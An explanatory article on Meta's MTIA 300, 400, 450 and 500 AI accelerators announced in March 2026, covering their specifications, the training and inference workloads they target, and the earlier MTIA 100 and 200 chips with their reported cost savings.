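# Meta's MTIA 300, 400, 450 and 500: the custom AI chips announced in March 2026

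## What Meta announced in March 2026

The Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA) is a family of chips that Meta develops to run AI models in its own data centres. Tech Brew's *Meta's chip shot* (2026) noted that the chips are strictly for internal use. On March 11, 2026, Meta announced four new generations, MTIA 300, 400, 450 and 500, which it plans to deploy by the end of 2027. They follow two earlier generations, now called MTIA 100 and MTIA 200. By the day of the announcement, Meta had put hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips into service.

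Meta published two texts that day. In a short newsroom statement, Meta (2026) set out the plan for a general audience. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) is a longer technical post by five people, including Yee Jiun Song, the vice president of engineering who also spoke to reporters about the chips. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Preparing to Deploy Four New Homegrown Chips to Handle AI* (2026) gave the motives as a wider choice of hardware, less reliance on outside chipmakers and lower costs. Meta said it would keep buying processors from several other companies while keeping MTIA at the centre of its infrastructure.

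Meta develops the chips with Broadcom, an American semiconductor company that helps other firms design their own processors. The two companies expanded their partnership in April 2026, Mujtaba reported in *Meta & Broadcom Announce Development of Custom AI Silicon*. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures the chips, according to Cherney (2026) in *Meta unveils plans for batch of in-house AI chips*.

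### Accelerators, training and inference

An accelerator is a processor that handles one kind of heavy work for a server's general-purpose processor. In AI, that work is mostly multiplication and addition on large grids of numbers, and an AI accelerator does many of these operations at once. The best-known accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which Nvidia and AMD sell on the open market. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, and they remain flexible enough to run a wide range of programs for different kinds of customers.

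A custom chip such as MTIA has one customer, so its designers know roughly which programs it will run. They can leave out what those programs do not need and use the silicon and electricity elsewhere. But they work from a forecast of what the models will need, and Meta says production usually comes about two years after the forecast, which is long enough for the programs to change.

Throughout its published material on the four chips, Meta distinguishes training from inference, and recommendation models from generative AI. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by working through large amounts of data. Inference runs the finished model to answer a request. Recommendation models rank the posts, videos and ads that a user might see, which Meta calls "ranking and recommendation", or R&R. Generative AI, or GenAI, produces new text or images, and includes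 large language models such as Meta's Llama. A chip that suits training a recommendation model may be a poor choice for running a language model, so each of the four chips has its own intended job.

Meta's case for making its own chips is largely financial. The relevant measure is total cost of ownership (TCO), which is the purchase price plus the cost of powering, cooling and operating the hardware over its life. A slower chip can be the better choice on this measure if it is cheap enough to buy and run. Meta called MTIA "much more cost efficient" than general-purpose chips for its own purposes, but on March 11 it published no cost figures for the four new chips.

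### Where each chip stood on the day

Only MTIA 300 was already doing production work when Meta announced the group. It was training recommendation models. Meta had finished testing MTIA 400 in its laboratories and described it as on the path to its data centres, without naming a date. The other two were further off: Meta scheduled mass deployment of MTIA 450 for early 2027 and of MTIA 500 for some later, unspecified point in the same year. (By mid-September engineers were testing the first samples of MTIA 450, according to 杨, in *Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署，旨在降低成本，减少对英伟达依赖*.)

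The announcement covered one chip in use, one that had passed its lab tests and two that Meta had yet to deliver. The performance figures for the last two were design targets.

### The specifications

Each of the four chips is a package of several chiplets, small pieces of silicon that together form a complete chip. MTIA 300 has one compute chiplet and two network chiplets. MTIA 400 has two compute chiplets. MTIA 500 has four smaller compute chiplets in a two-by-two square, two network chiplets, and one chiplet that connects the package to the host server. Meta can replace one chiplet and keep the rest, and it can have each chiplet made with the cheapest manufacturing process that suits its purpose.

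Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) chips surround the compute chiplets in the same package. Capacity is how much data the memory holds, in gigabytes (GB), and bandwidth is how fast data can move between the memory and the processor, in terabytes per second (TB/s). Meta considers HBM bandwidth the most important factor in GenAI inference, so it doubled the bandwidth between MTIA 400 and MTIA 450.

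Computing speed is measured in FLOPS, floating-point operations per second. One petaflop per second (PFLOPS) is 10^15 operations per second. The figure means little without the number format, because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, but with less precision. BF16 uses 16 bits per number and FP8 uses eight. MX8 and MX4 use about eight and four bits, and in both, each block of values shares one scale factor.

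Many models are too large for a single accelerator or run too slowly on one, so the chips have to work in groups. Scale-up links join a small group at very high speed, so its chips can exchange data almost continuously. Slower scale-out links join these groups across a data centre. A scale-up group has 16 chips for the MTIA 300 and 72 for the MTIA 400, 450 and 500.

| | MTIA 300 | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 |
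|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main workload | Training recommendation models | General | GenAI inference | GenAI inference |
| Status on March 11, 2026 | In production | Lab tests finished | Due early 2027 | Due during 2027 |
| Compute in BF16 (PFLOPS) | 0.6 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Compute in FP8/MX8 (PFLOPS) | 1.2 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Compute in MX4 (PFLOPS) | – | 12 | 21 | 30 |
| HBM capacity (GB) | 216 | 288 | 288 | 384–512 |
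| HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | 6.1 | 9.2 | 18.4 | 27.6 |
| Scale-up group (chips) | 16 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Scale-up bandwidth per chip, one way (TB/s) | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Scale-out bandwidth per chip, one way (GB/s) | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Module power, thermal design (W) | 800 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,700 |

Meta published its specifications as an image, which journalists have typed out. The fullest copy is in Zuhair's *Meta ‘Sprays Out’ Four MTIA AI Chips in Two Years*, but it lists only three MX4 values for four chips, so a reader could easily match them to the wrong chips. The copy in Tom's Hardware's *Meta reveals four new MTIA chips built for AI inference* has a dash for MTIA 300's MX4 value. The two copies agree on every figure they share.

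The ratios in Meta's text provide an independent check on these figures. Meta said MX4 compute rises 75% from MTIA 400 to MTIA 450 and 43% from MTIA 450 to MTIA 500. Going from 12 to 21 to 30 PFLOPS gives those percentages, which confirms where the dash belongs. From MTIA 300 to MTIA 400, the 400% gain in FP8 compute matches 1.2 and 6 PFLOPS, and the 51% gain in memory bandwidth matches 6.1 and 9.2 TB/s. Bandwidth then doubles with MTIA 450 and rises by another 50% with MTIA 500, as Meta said it would, for a 4.5-fold increase across the series. Meta also said that MTIA 450 runs six times as fast in MX4 as in 16-bit formats, which matches 21 and 3.5 PFLOPS.

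Memory capacity matches Meta's claim a little less closely, rising 78% from 288 to 512 GB where Meta wrote "up to 80%". SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts internally developed AI chips for inference workloads* (2026) gave 516 GB for MTIA 500, which would also round to about 80%, but the typed-out tables all have 512, so 516 is probably a misprint. The headline claim of 25 times more compute from MTIA 300 to MTIA 500 compares 8-bit arithmetic on the older chip with 4-bit arithmetic on the newer one. At 8 bits on both, the table shows an increase of a little over eightfold.

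Meta's networking figures count traffic in one direction only, so they have to be doubled for a comparison with vendors that add both directions together. The 1 TB/s for MTIA 300 also seems to be a ceiling. *MTIA 300* (Krishnamurthy and Bland, 2026) confirmed the group of 16 and gave the bandwidth within it as "up to" 1 TB/s. The chip has twelve network interfaces of 100 GB/s each, and reaching 1 TB/s inside the group takes ten of them. *HCCL* (Bland, Antunes and colleagues, 2026) described an initial configuration in which eight interfaces serve the scale-up group, for a total of 800 GB/s, while two serve scale-out and two are held in reserve. Meta can rewire the interfaces as its needs change, so both figures can be right for different installations.

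The power figures come from the copied table, and Meta's text gives no ratio to check them against. Thermal design power is roughly the heat that a cooling system must be able to remove when a chip is working hard. It was 90 watts for the accelerator that Meta presented in April 2024, as SiliconANGLE recalled, and is 1,700 watts for MTIA 500. With 72 chips in a rack, the accelerators have a combined thermal design power of about 86 kilowatts for MTIA 400 and about 122 for MTIA 500, excluding switches and host processors. Meta intends to use the same chassis, rack and network design for both. For MTIA 400 it showed a system with air-assisted liquid cooling, in which liquid carries heat away from the chips and air then cools the liquid, so that older data centres without a building-wide liquid supply can house it. With its cooling equipment, the system is about the size of several server racks,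 Cherney reported.

### A common error about MTIA 300

Much of the coverage wrongly described all four products as inference chips. Constellation Research's *Meta launches new set of AI chips* did so in its opening line, and the headlines at SiliconANGLE and Tom's Hardware gave the same impression, although the Tom's Hardware article was accurate. remio's *Meta Deployed MTIA Chips Weeks After Signing Its Biggest NVIDIA Deal Yet* also said that MTIA 300 was used for recommendation inference, with a 44% saving in total cost of ownership over GPUs. Meta had reported that saving the year before, for the older MTIA 200.

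Meta announced MTIA 300 for training recommendation models. It said so in both of its March 11 texts and in the workload row of its table. In August, Meta engineers Krishnamurthy and Bland called MTIA 300 the first chip in the family optimised for such training. The chip can also run inference, though Bland and colleagues say this is not its main use. They describe work to make it respond faster, partly for MTIA 300 itself and partly to prepare for later MTIA chips.

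MTIA was known for recommendation inference, and Meta presented the new series under the slogan "inference first", which it applied to MTIA 450 and MTIA 500. Meta labelled MTIA 400 "general" in its table and said the chip could handle every kind of workload, but it expected to use all three chips mainly for GenAI inference into 2027.

### Meta's three principles

The first of the three principles in Meta's strategy is speed. Meta said it could release a new chip about every six months, while the industry usually takes one to two years. Reuse is supposed to make this possible, because engineers can improve one chiplet at a time and put the finished chip into an existing rack. Each generation can then take in recent changes in AI models and in memory or packaging technology. Song told Cherney that the six-month interval reflected how quickly Meta was building data centres. He also conceded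 to CNBC, in remarks that Tech Brew quoted, that this pace is unusual for any chip team.

Meta took an "inference first" approach to MTIA 450 and MTIA 500, designing them around GenAI inference, though they can take on other work, including GenAI training, when needed. Meta says that makers of mainstream GPUs instead design for the most demanding job, the large-scale initial training of generative models, and that customers then use the same hardware for inference, often at a worse price. Meta is betting on growth in inference demand, which Song told Cherney is "exploding at the moment."

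The remaining principle concerns software. Meta built MTIA from the start to work with PyTorch, vLLM and Triton. PyTorch, which originated at Meta, is the framework in which most AI developers write their models. vLLM runs language models efficiently, and Triton is a language for writing the small, fast routines that run on an accelerator. Developers should therefore be able to move a model to MTIA without rewriting it for the chip, and Meta said that it can deploy production models on GPUs and MTIA at the same time. The racks also follow the standards of the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs.

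## What recommendation models and language models ask of a chip

Meta uses recommendation models on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, including for the short videos called Reels. It uses language models in its assistant, Meta AI. The same chip can run either kind, but what takes up the chip's time differs between them, and that difference explains much of the change in design from MTIA 300 to MTIA 500.

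### One request to a recommendation model

When someone opens Instagram, Meta has far too many posts and ads to score each one carefully, so it narrows them down in stages. *Meta's Second Generation AI Chip* (Coburn, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes three. Retrieval models cut millions of candidates to between 10,000 and 100,000. Early-stage ranking models cut those to hundreds, which late-stage models then rank using far more arithmetic per candidate. For ads, the first stage cuts tens of millions of candidates to a few thousand, according to *Explaining MTIA* (Rijo, 2026).

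Coburn and colleagues include HSTU among their examples from Meta's production systems. This newer design treats a person's history as a sequence, much as a language model treats a text.

| Model | Candidates | Model size | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 1 million | 50–100 GB | 1–10 million per candidate |
| Early-stage ranking | 10,000 | 100–300 GB | 10–100 million per candidate |
| Late-stage ranking | 100 | 100–300 GB | 0.2–2 billion per candidate |
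| HSTU retrieval | Hundreds of millions | 1 TB | 10 billion per request |
| HSTU ranking | Similar to ranking | 2 TB | 80 billion per request |

For each post that reaches the last stage, the model receives a set of features describing the viewer and the post. Some features are quantities, such as the viewer's age. Engineers call these dense features, and they go into a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small stack of layers, each connecting every input to every output. Other features are categories, such as the post's ID or the viewer's language. The size of an ID number means nothing, so the model uses it as a row number in an embedding table and reads the list of numbers in that row. Training has adjusted those numbers so that posts with similar audiences tend to have similar rows.

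Some features consist of many IDs, such as the videos somebody has watched lately. Simpler models pool the rows for these IDs, for example by adding them. Interaction layers then combine the rows with each other and with the output of the MLP, because a post's appeal depends on who sees it. The last layer produces a score, typically the chance of a click or, for an ad, of a purchase. Meta's software sorts the candidates by their scores.

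An embedding table needs a row for every ID it covers. For example, a table with a billion rows of 128 numbers has 128 billion parameters, whereas a fully connected layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has about one million. Embeddings made up 90% of the size of the models in the table above. In Meta's August post on MTIA 300, Krishnamurthy and Bland said the tables can hold over 99% of a model's parameters. Meta (2026) reported that GEM, the large model behind its ad recommendations, has trillions of embedding parameters and billions of dense ones.

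At two bytes per number, the billion-row table would need 256 GB. That is more than the 216 GB of HBM on an MTIA 300, and a real model has many tables. The 2 TB HSTU model would fill nine such chips and part of a tenth, not counting the memory needed for the calculation itself. Engineers therefore split, or shard, the tables across chips.

Looking up 16-bit rows and adding them together takes only one addition for every two bytes read. At its peak, MTIA 300 can do about 100 BF16 operations in the time it needs to read one byte from HBM, so lookups alone would leave almost all of its arithmetic capacity idle. The dense layers use more of that capacity, but they are small. Scoring 100 candidates at 2 billion operations each takes 200 billion operations, or a third of a millisecond at the same peak rate.

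The bottleneck also differs between stages of the funnel. Coburn and colleagues found that retrieval models do so little work per candidate that the link between the host processor and the accelerator can slow them down. Memory bandwidth tends to limit early-stage ranking. Late-stage models vary more than 60-fold in size and complexity, so one chip has to handle a wide range of demands even within this single job.

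### One step of training

Training uses past events, such as a post that Meta showed to somebody, along with a record of what that person did. The chips work through these examples in batches. In the classic arrangement, one step goes like this:

1. Each chip takes its own local batch and sends the IDs in it to the chips that hold the matching table rows. This exchange is an AllToAll, in which every chip sends different data to every other chip.
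2. The chips that hold the rows look them up and send them back in a second AllToAll.
3. Each chip runs its batch through its own copy of the dense layers and compares the scores with what people really did. It then works backwards through the layers to find out how a change in each parameter would have changed the error. These results are the gradients.
4. The gradients for the embedding rows travel back to the chips that hold those rows, and each chip updates its part of the tables.
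5. An AllReduce adds up the gradients for the dense layers across all chips and gives every chip the total, so that all the copies change in the same way.

Engineers call this hybrid parallelism because the chips divide up the tables but each keep a full copy of the dense layers. Bland and colleagues recorded the traffic in two real training jobs, at scales of 40 and 256 accelerators, and found mostly medium to large transfers. Besides AllToAll and AllReduce, the jobs used AllGather for the optimizer, which updates the parameters. AllGather collects data from all the chips and gives each chip the full set. AllToAll takes the most communication time in recommendation models.

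Any of these exchanges can leave chips waiting. The interaction layers cannot start on a batch until its rows arrive, though software can hide some of the delay by working on another batch meanwhile. According to Meta's post on GEM, a step lasts as long as the slowest chip takes, and each chip takes the longer of its computing time and its communication time. For GEM, the most heavily loaded chip had about 15% more work than the average, because some users have a history of a few hundred events and others have tens of thousands.

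Adding chips does not solve this problem. Each chip does less computing, but more chips take part in every AllToAll, and the effective bandwidth between servers falls as that number grows. Meta's engineers first divided the GPUs that train GEM into groups of, for example, 256, with each group holding a full set of tables. That shortened the exchanges but used a lot of memory, so they then spread the copies across the groups and had the GPUs reassemble the parts they needed at each step.

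Communication can also take up computing resources. On GPUs, the programs that carry out collectives run on the same cores as the model. Meta said this reduced GEM's efficiency by up to 15% before it moved some of that work to other hardware. MTIA 300 has separate message engines for communication.

Accounts differ on whether communication or memory limits training more. Krishnamurthy and Bland call communication the bottleneck, in a post promoting a chip with unusually strong networking. At the Hot Chips conference in August, Meta's presenters stressed memory instead, according to ServeTheHome's *Meta’s MTIA Custom AI Silicon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). GEM offers some independent evidence, because it trains on several thousand GPUs. Even after Meta doubled GEM's efficiency over a year, it uses 20–25% of the GPUs' peak arithmetic. Meta says it now hides most of the communication behind computation,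 and it attributes much of the shortfall to irregular sequence lengths, awkward matrix shapes and operations that wait on memory. So communication is a serious constraint that engineers can partly work around, and a chip's peak FLOPS is a poor guide to how fast it will train such a model.

Training is harder to move to a new chip than inference, for reasons beyond bandwidth. It also needs code for the backward pass and the optimizer. Drawing on Meta's experience with AMD's GPUs, *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers run orders of magnitude more training trials than they produce finished models, so nobody can tune each job by hand.

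### One request to a language model

*Infrastructure Explained*, a Meta press release carried by WebWire in June 2026, gives the example of a visitor to a city who asks Meta AI aloud for the best vegan options nearby. A model named Muse Spark produces the reply. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through many layers in sequence. Each layer has an attention part, which relates each token to the ones before it, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

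The first stage is prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt at once. The chip can fetch a block of weights (the model's parameters) from memory and apply it to every token in the prompt, so it does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads. The chip's arithmetic speed therefore usually limits prefill.

During prefill the model also computes two lists of numbers for each token in each layer, a key and a value. To process a later token, the attention part compares it with the keys of all earlier tokens, gives each earlier token a weight, and averages their values using those weights. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the chip stores them in a key-value (KV) cache instead of recomputing them at every step. The cache grows in proportion to the combined length of the prompt and the answer, as *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference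 Hardware* (2026) explained.

In the next stage, decode, the model produces one token at a time and adds each to the text before producing another. It cannot start the tenth word of the restaurant list before it has the ninth. For each new token, the chip must reread the weights and the whole KV cache. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and is used for one multiplication and one addition, so with a single user the chip does about one operation per byte. The arithmetic units finish almost at once and then wait for more weights, so memory bandwidth largely determines the speed of the answer.

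Batching requests from many users helps because the chip reads the weights once for the whole batch. One request can keep a GPU busy during prefill, but decode needs tens to hundreds at a time to make full use of the GPU's memory bandwidth, according to *InfiniLoRA* (2026). Batching doesn't reduce cache reads, though. Each conversation has its own cache, which the chip must read separately, so attention during decode stays limited by bandwidth however large the batch, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) noted.

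Many recent language models also have mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers, which replace a layer's single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, the experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026) briefly describes the scheme. It lets a model have far more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token, but the system needs enough memory to hold them all, and batching becomes less effective. If 100 people are waiting for their next token and the router chooses 8 of 128 experts for each, an average expert handles only about six tokens, so the chip fetches that expert's weights to do very little arithmetic. *ThAME* (2026) describes the result as saturated memory bandwidth and idle compute units.

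MoE layers also share the communication pattern of recommendation models. Engineers usually spread the experts over several chips, so each token has to be sent to the chips that hold the experts it needs. Bland and colleagues describe this as an AllToAll whose sizes depend on what the router has just decided, so software cannot prepare the whole exchange in advance. The messages are much smaller than in training, and the delay before each one matters more than the total volume.

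Prefill and decode put such different loads on a chip that, when they share hardware, a long prompt can delay other users' answers. Operators therefore often run the two stages on separate machines and pass the KV cache from the prefill machine to the decode machine. MTIA supports this through its vLLM plug-in.

### Which chip Meta designed for which work

Meta's four main categories of AI work combine training or inference with recommendation or generative models. The chips fit into them as follows.

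| Workload | Main constraints | MTIA chips designed for it | Examples at Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation inference | Memory, plus arithmetic in late-stage ranking | MTIA 100, MTIA 200 | Choosing posts, Reels and ads |
| Recommendation training | Communication and memory | MTIA 300 | Training the models that rank them |
| Generative inference | Arithmetic in prefill, memory bandwidth in decode | MTIA 400 (as a general chip), MTIA 450, MTIA 500 | Answering questions in Meta AI |
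| Generative training | Arithmetic | None as its main purpose | Training the Muse models on Nvidia GPUs |

MTIA 400 is the hardest to classify as a chip for recommendation models or for language models. ServeTheHome called it a return to inference for a broader range of models, but it has two kinds of cache for embeddings, which a chip purely for language models would have no use for. One of them keeps the most heavily used parts of the embedding tables close to the accelerator.

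The ratio of peak BF16 compute to memory bandwidth rose from about 100 operations per byte in MTIA 300 to about 330 in MTIA 400, as Meta turned to generative AI. It fell to about 190 in MTIA 450 and 180 in MTIA 500 because Meta raised bandwidth faster than compute to speed up decode. The drop is smaller in MX4, from about 1,300 to 1,100. Meta said it added MX4 compute in MTIA 450 to speed up MoE layers.

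Meta planned a chip for both training and inference, code-named Olympus, for 2028 or 2029, but cancelled it. Yee Jiun Song said that paying about 30% more for a chip that did both would be unacceptable at the scale Meta is building, 杨 reported in September. Song described the current series as workhorses for general inference and said they were not meant for the market in extremely fast responses. Meta Superintelligence Labs, which develops the Muse models, tells the chip engineers what future models will need so that the engineers can tune the designs.

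Meta trains its Muse models on GPUs rather than MTIA chips. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained the models, including the recent Muse Wonder, on the first phase of a cluster in Ohio that now has hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The hardware platforms it lists for the cluster are all Nvidia's.

Meta also runs its recommendation models on a mix of chips. Andromeda, which makes the first selection of ads, has run on Nvidia, AMD and MTIA chips since at least January 2026. GEM trains on GPUs and transfers what it learns to hundreds of smaller models that handle live traffic. Meta has not published which chips run each of the smaller models, Rijo noted, so nobody outside the company can tell what share of ad decisions is computed on MTIA.

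### How the mix has shifted

In mid-2025, recommendation models still made up the majority of inference at Meta, according to Coburn and colleagues. Generative AI, then mostly Llama, had a smaller role in features such as writing text and creating images for advertisers. In its March 2026 announcement, Meta called recommendation its dominant workload "before GenAI took off", which implies that the balance had changed, but it gave no percentages. Meta also said it had tested MTIA with language models such as Llama, but the large-scale deployments it cited were for recommendation inference.

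Demand for generative inference has grown since then. Muse is now also the name of a personal AI agent. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to Global News' *Meta's AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). He also plans to make Muse use computing power ten times as efficiently within a year, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026). Agents tend to work through longer texts and more steps than a chatbot answering a single question, so they need larger KV caches and more decoding. Krishnamurthy and Bland expect these uses to make messages between chips smaller, more frequent and more sensitive to delay.

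Recommendation models have become more like language models. HSTU replaces simple pooling with attention over hundreds of past events, and models like it need 10 to 100 times as much computation per request as the most demanding older ones. Zhang and colleagues report that enlarging the dense part of a recommendation model improves its predictions in a fairly regular way, as with language models, so Meta has a reason to keep adding computation as well as enlarging its tables. Over the 12 months before its August post, Meta quadrupled the computation used to train GEM.

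## The chips of 2023 and 2024

Meta built the first two MTIA generations only for recommendation inference. It presented MTIA 100 in May 2023 as MTIA v1. It presented MTIA 200 in April 2024 as its next-generation chip, and its engineers later called that chip MTIA 2i. MTIA 200 has ranked posts and ads since 2024, and nearly all the public evidence on what a Meta chip costs in daily use comes from it.

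### MTIA 100

Meta first ran its recommendation models on ordinary server processors (CPUs). It then added Intel's NNPI inference chip, and brought in GPUs when the models outgrew that chip. At the 2023 launch event, which The Next Platform covered, the Meta engineer Joel Coburn said GPUs had plenty of computing power and memory bandwidth. But he said they ran real recommendation models inefficiently even after a lot of software tuning, which made them expensive to deploy for inference.

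The chip that Meta designed in 2020 was small and used little power. Its thermal design power was 25 watts, and its peak speed was 102.4 trillion operations per second in INT8, a format that stores whole numbers in eight bits (Meta, 2023). It was half as fast in 16-bit floating point. Each server held twelve of the chips.

Meta tested MTIA 100 against an NNPI and an unnamed GPU on five recommendation models of low to high complexity. It measured useful arithmetic per watt, which is only one part of the total cost of ownership. Meta found MTIA 100 more efficient than both other chips on the two low-complexity and two medium-complexity models. On the more demanding medium-complexity model, it reached 0.063 TFLOPS per watt, compared with 0.052 for the GPU (1,000 TFLOPS make one PFLOPS). On the high-complexity model, the GPU was about twice as efficient, at 0.129 TFLOPS per watt compared with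 0.061 for MTIA 100. Meta said it had not yet optimised its software for such models, whereas the GPU's software already handled large calculations well.

Both chips' scores look very low compared with their specifications. According to *Meta Custom Silicon* (Patel and Wong, 2023), the whole MTIA server drew 780 watts, or 65 per chip. At that power, the chip's 51.2 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic would be almost 0.8 TFLOPS per watt, so on these two models MTIA 100 did less than a tenth of the arithmetic it was capable of. Meta said in the same post that a significant share of the running time was spent on networking and communication.

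Patel and Wong objected to the choice of GPU. After asking around, they concluded that it seemed to be from Nvidia's older Ampere generation. They wrote that MTIA 100 would have lower performance per watt than Nvidia's newer chips in most workloads. They also pointed out that MTIA 100 was already old, since the markings on the one in Meta's video dated from August 2021. The comparison was therefore a reasonable test of the engineers' work, but it was little help to anyone deciding what to buy in 2023. The Next Platform compared the peak INT8 speed of whole servers and got 1.58 trillion operations per second per watt for Meta's and 1.57 trillion for one with Nvidia's new H100 GPUs. With peaks this close, the outcome depended on how much of its peak each server could reach on Meta's models.

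The other objection was that Meta barely used the chip. Reuters' *Inside Meta's scramble to catch up on AI* (2023) cited two people who said that Meta's mix of CPUs and its own inference chip had by 2021 proved slower, less efficient and less flexible than GPUs. Meta had planned a large rollout for 2022, but according to one source, executives cancelled it and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs instead. Meta declined to comment on the chip's performance, the order or whether it had abandoned the chip. When Meta published the details of MTIA 100 a month later, Paul and Nellis repeated that the company had no plans to deploy it widely and was already working on a successor. In *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders*, Joshi judged the chip mediocre from Meta's own data.

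The reports of a cancelled rollout come from anonymous sources, but they are consistent with Meta's later description of MTIA 100, which Coburn and colleagues called "experimental" in 2025. Meta has never broken down its total of hundreds of thousands of deployed chips by generation, but presumably almost all of the early ones were MTIA 200.

### MTIA 200 and its cheap memory

By 2024 a GPU shortage had given Meta another reason to want its own inference chip, as generative AI was competing for the same GPUs. *Next Gen MTIA* (Maddury, Kansal and Wu, 2024) listed the shortage alongside the gap between a GPU's peak and effective performance. MTIA 200 could run software written for MTIA 100, so Meta had it handling traffic within days of receiving the first chips. In less than nine months, it was running production models in 16 data-centre regions.

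Meta (2024) described an eight-by-eight grid of processing elements, the repeated compute blocks of an MTIA chip, with a peak of 177 TFLOPS in BF16 and twice that in INT8. The thermal design power rose to 90 watts (Coburn and colleagues later gave 85). In Meta's tests of four models, MTIA 200 was three times as fast as MTIA 100. A complete MTIA 200 system had twice as many chips as an MTIA 100 system and handled six times as much work, but only 1.5 times as much per watt.

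Most data-centre accelerators use HBM, but for MTIA 200 Meta chose 64 to 128 GB of LPDDR, the cheaper, low-power memory found in laptops. LPDDR is slower than HBM and supplies 204.8 GB per second here. To compensate, Meta put 256 MB of SRAM on the chip. This SRAM supplies 2.7 TB per second, but SRAM takes up so much silicon that a chip can hold only a little of it.

At peak BF16 speed, the chip performs about 860 operations in the time LPDDR takes to deliver one byte, and about 65 in the time SRAM takes. A program that fetched everything from LPDDR would leave the arithmetic units idle nearly all the time, so the design works only if most of the data comes from SRAM.

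Recommendation inference makes that possible. The output of each layer in the model, called its activations, is the input to the next. Meta's software reserves enough SRAM for these activations and reuses the same space throughout. The rest of the SRAM caches weights and embedding rows. Coburn and colleagues found that more than 95% of memory accesses in the dense layers go to SRAM. LPDDR therefore supplies at most one byte in twenty, so its 204.8 GB per second can support about 4 TB per second of total traffic, more than the SRAM can deliver.

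Embedding tables are a harder case because they are far too large for SRAM and a model reads scattered rows from them. Even so, the cache handled 40–60% of the lookups, which surprised Meta's engineers. Lookups also take a shrinking share of the time as the dense layers grow. LPDDR therefore suits these tables, since it can hold many rows cheaply and most requests need only a few of them.

A larger batch gets more use out of each weight the chip fetches, but it also produces more activations, and the chip slows sharply once those overflow the SRAM. Meta built an automatic tuning system that creates versions of a model with different batch sizes, replays recorded traffic through them and keeps the fastest.

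The design does not suit language models. Coburn and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MTIA 200, which met their limit of 600 milliseconds for the first token but missed their limit of 60 milliseconds for each later token. It missed the second limit because the model occupies 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, and reading 14 GB from LPDDR takes about 68 milliseconds, not counting the KV cache.

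The limit for recommendation models is less clear. Coburn and colleagues say in one place that MTIA 200 cannot reach 2 billion operations per candidate, and in another that they expect it to handle at least that many. The most demanding of the nine models for which they published efficiency figures needs 1 billion.

### The 44% saving

Coburn and colleagues reported at the 2025 International Symposium on Computer Architecture that, for the models Meta had put into production on MTIA 200, the total cost of ownership was on average 44% lower than on GPUs.

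The baseline was Meta's own production server, which had eight GPUs of an unnamed type. A server with 24 of the smaller MTIA 200 chips had about the same total performance, so three of these chips roughly matched one GPU. Both servers used the same basic platform, Grand Teton.

Before moving a model, Meta ran it on both kinds of hardware in the same data-centre regions and split live user traffic between them. Engineers compared latency, error rates, prediction accuracy and business results such as advertising revenue. Quality was comparable, which matters because a cheaper chip that ranked ads slightly worse could easily lose Meta more money than it saved.

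Coburn and colleagues published the work done per unit of cost and per watt for nine production models, with the GPU set to 1. The saving in the table below is calculated from the cost figure, so a chip that does twice the work per dollar does the same work for half the money.

| Model | Million operations per candidate | Work per unit of cost | Implied saving | Work per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
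| Low complexity 1 | 15 | 2.02 | 50% | 1.21 |
| Low complexity 2 | 50 | 1.52 | 34% | 0.91 |
| Low complexity 3 | 57 | 1.53 | 35% | 0.90 |
| Low complexity 4 | 91 | 1.68 | 40% | 1.01 |
| Low complexity 5 | 105 | 2.10 | 52% | 1.20 |
| High complexity 1 | 480 | 1.80 | 44% | 1.06 |
| High complexity 2 | 600 | 1.33 | 25% | 0.80 |
| High complexity 3 | 940 | 1.70 | 41% | 1.02 |
| High complexity 4 | 1,000 | 1.38 | 28% | 0.83 |

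The simple average of these savings is about 39%. Meta may have reached 44% by giving more weight to heavily used models or by including models outside the nine. The 44% figure is plausible, but the paper does not explain the calculation, so nobody outside Meta can reproduce it.

The two kinds of hardware are about equally energy efficient. The average ratio for work per watt is 0.99, and the GPU did better on four of the nine models. Lower electricity bills therefore cannot account for much of the saving, and most of it presumably comes from cheaper hardware. Coburn and colleagues gave no prices and did not say whether their total includes the cost of designing the chip. In 2023, a reader commenting on The Next Platform's article had pointed out that Meta is its chips' only customer, so it cannot spread development costs over thousands of buyers as an ordinary chipmaker does.

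Part of the advantage comes from the chip's size. Meta has to keep spare capacity for busy hours, and a half-used large GPU wastes more than a half-used small chip. MTIA 200's efficiency relative to GPUs was 5% to 90% better in production than in tests with replayed traffic, and Coburn and colleagues attributed some of that difference to fluctuating user demand. A small, cheap GPU might share this benefit, but they did not test one.

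The 44% figure also covers only models that Meta chose to move. Its engineers left unsuitable ones on GPUs, so the figure doesn't measure what Meta would save by moving everything.

### Changing a model to suit the chip

Meta's engineers had to work for these results. The third high-complexity model in the table is among Meta's five most important recommendation models and generates a significant part of its advertising revenue. When they first tried it on MTIA 200, it did half as much work per unit of cost as on GPUs. Eight months later, it did about 1.8 times as much as on GPUs. During that time, other engineers kept improving the model's predictions, and the arithmetic per candidate grew from 140 million to 940 million operations.

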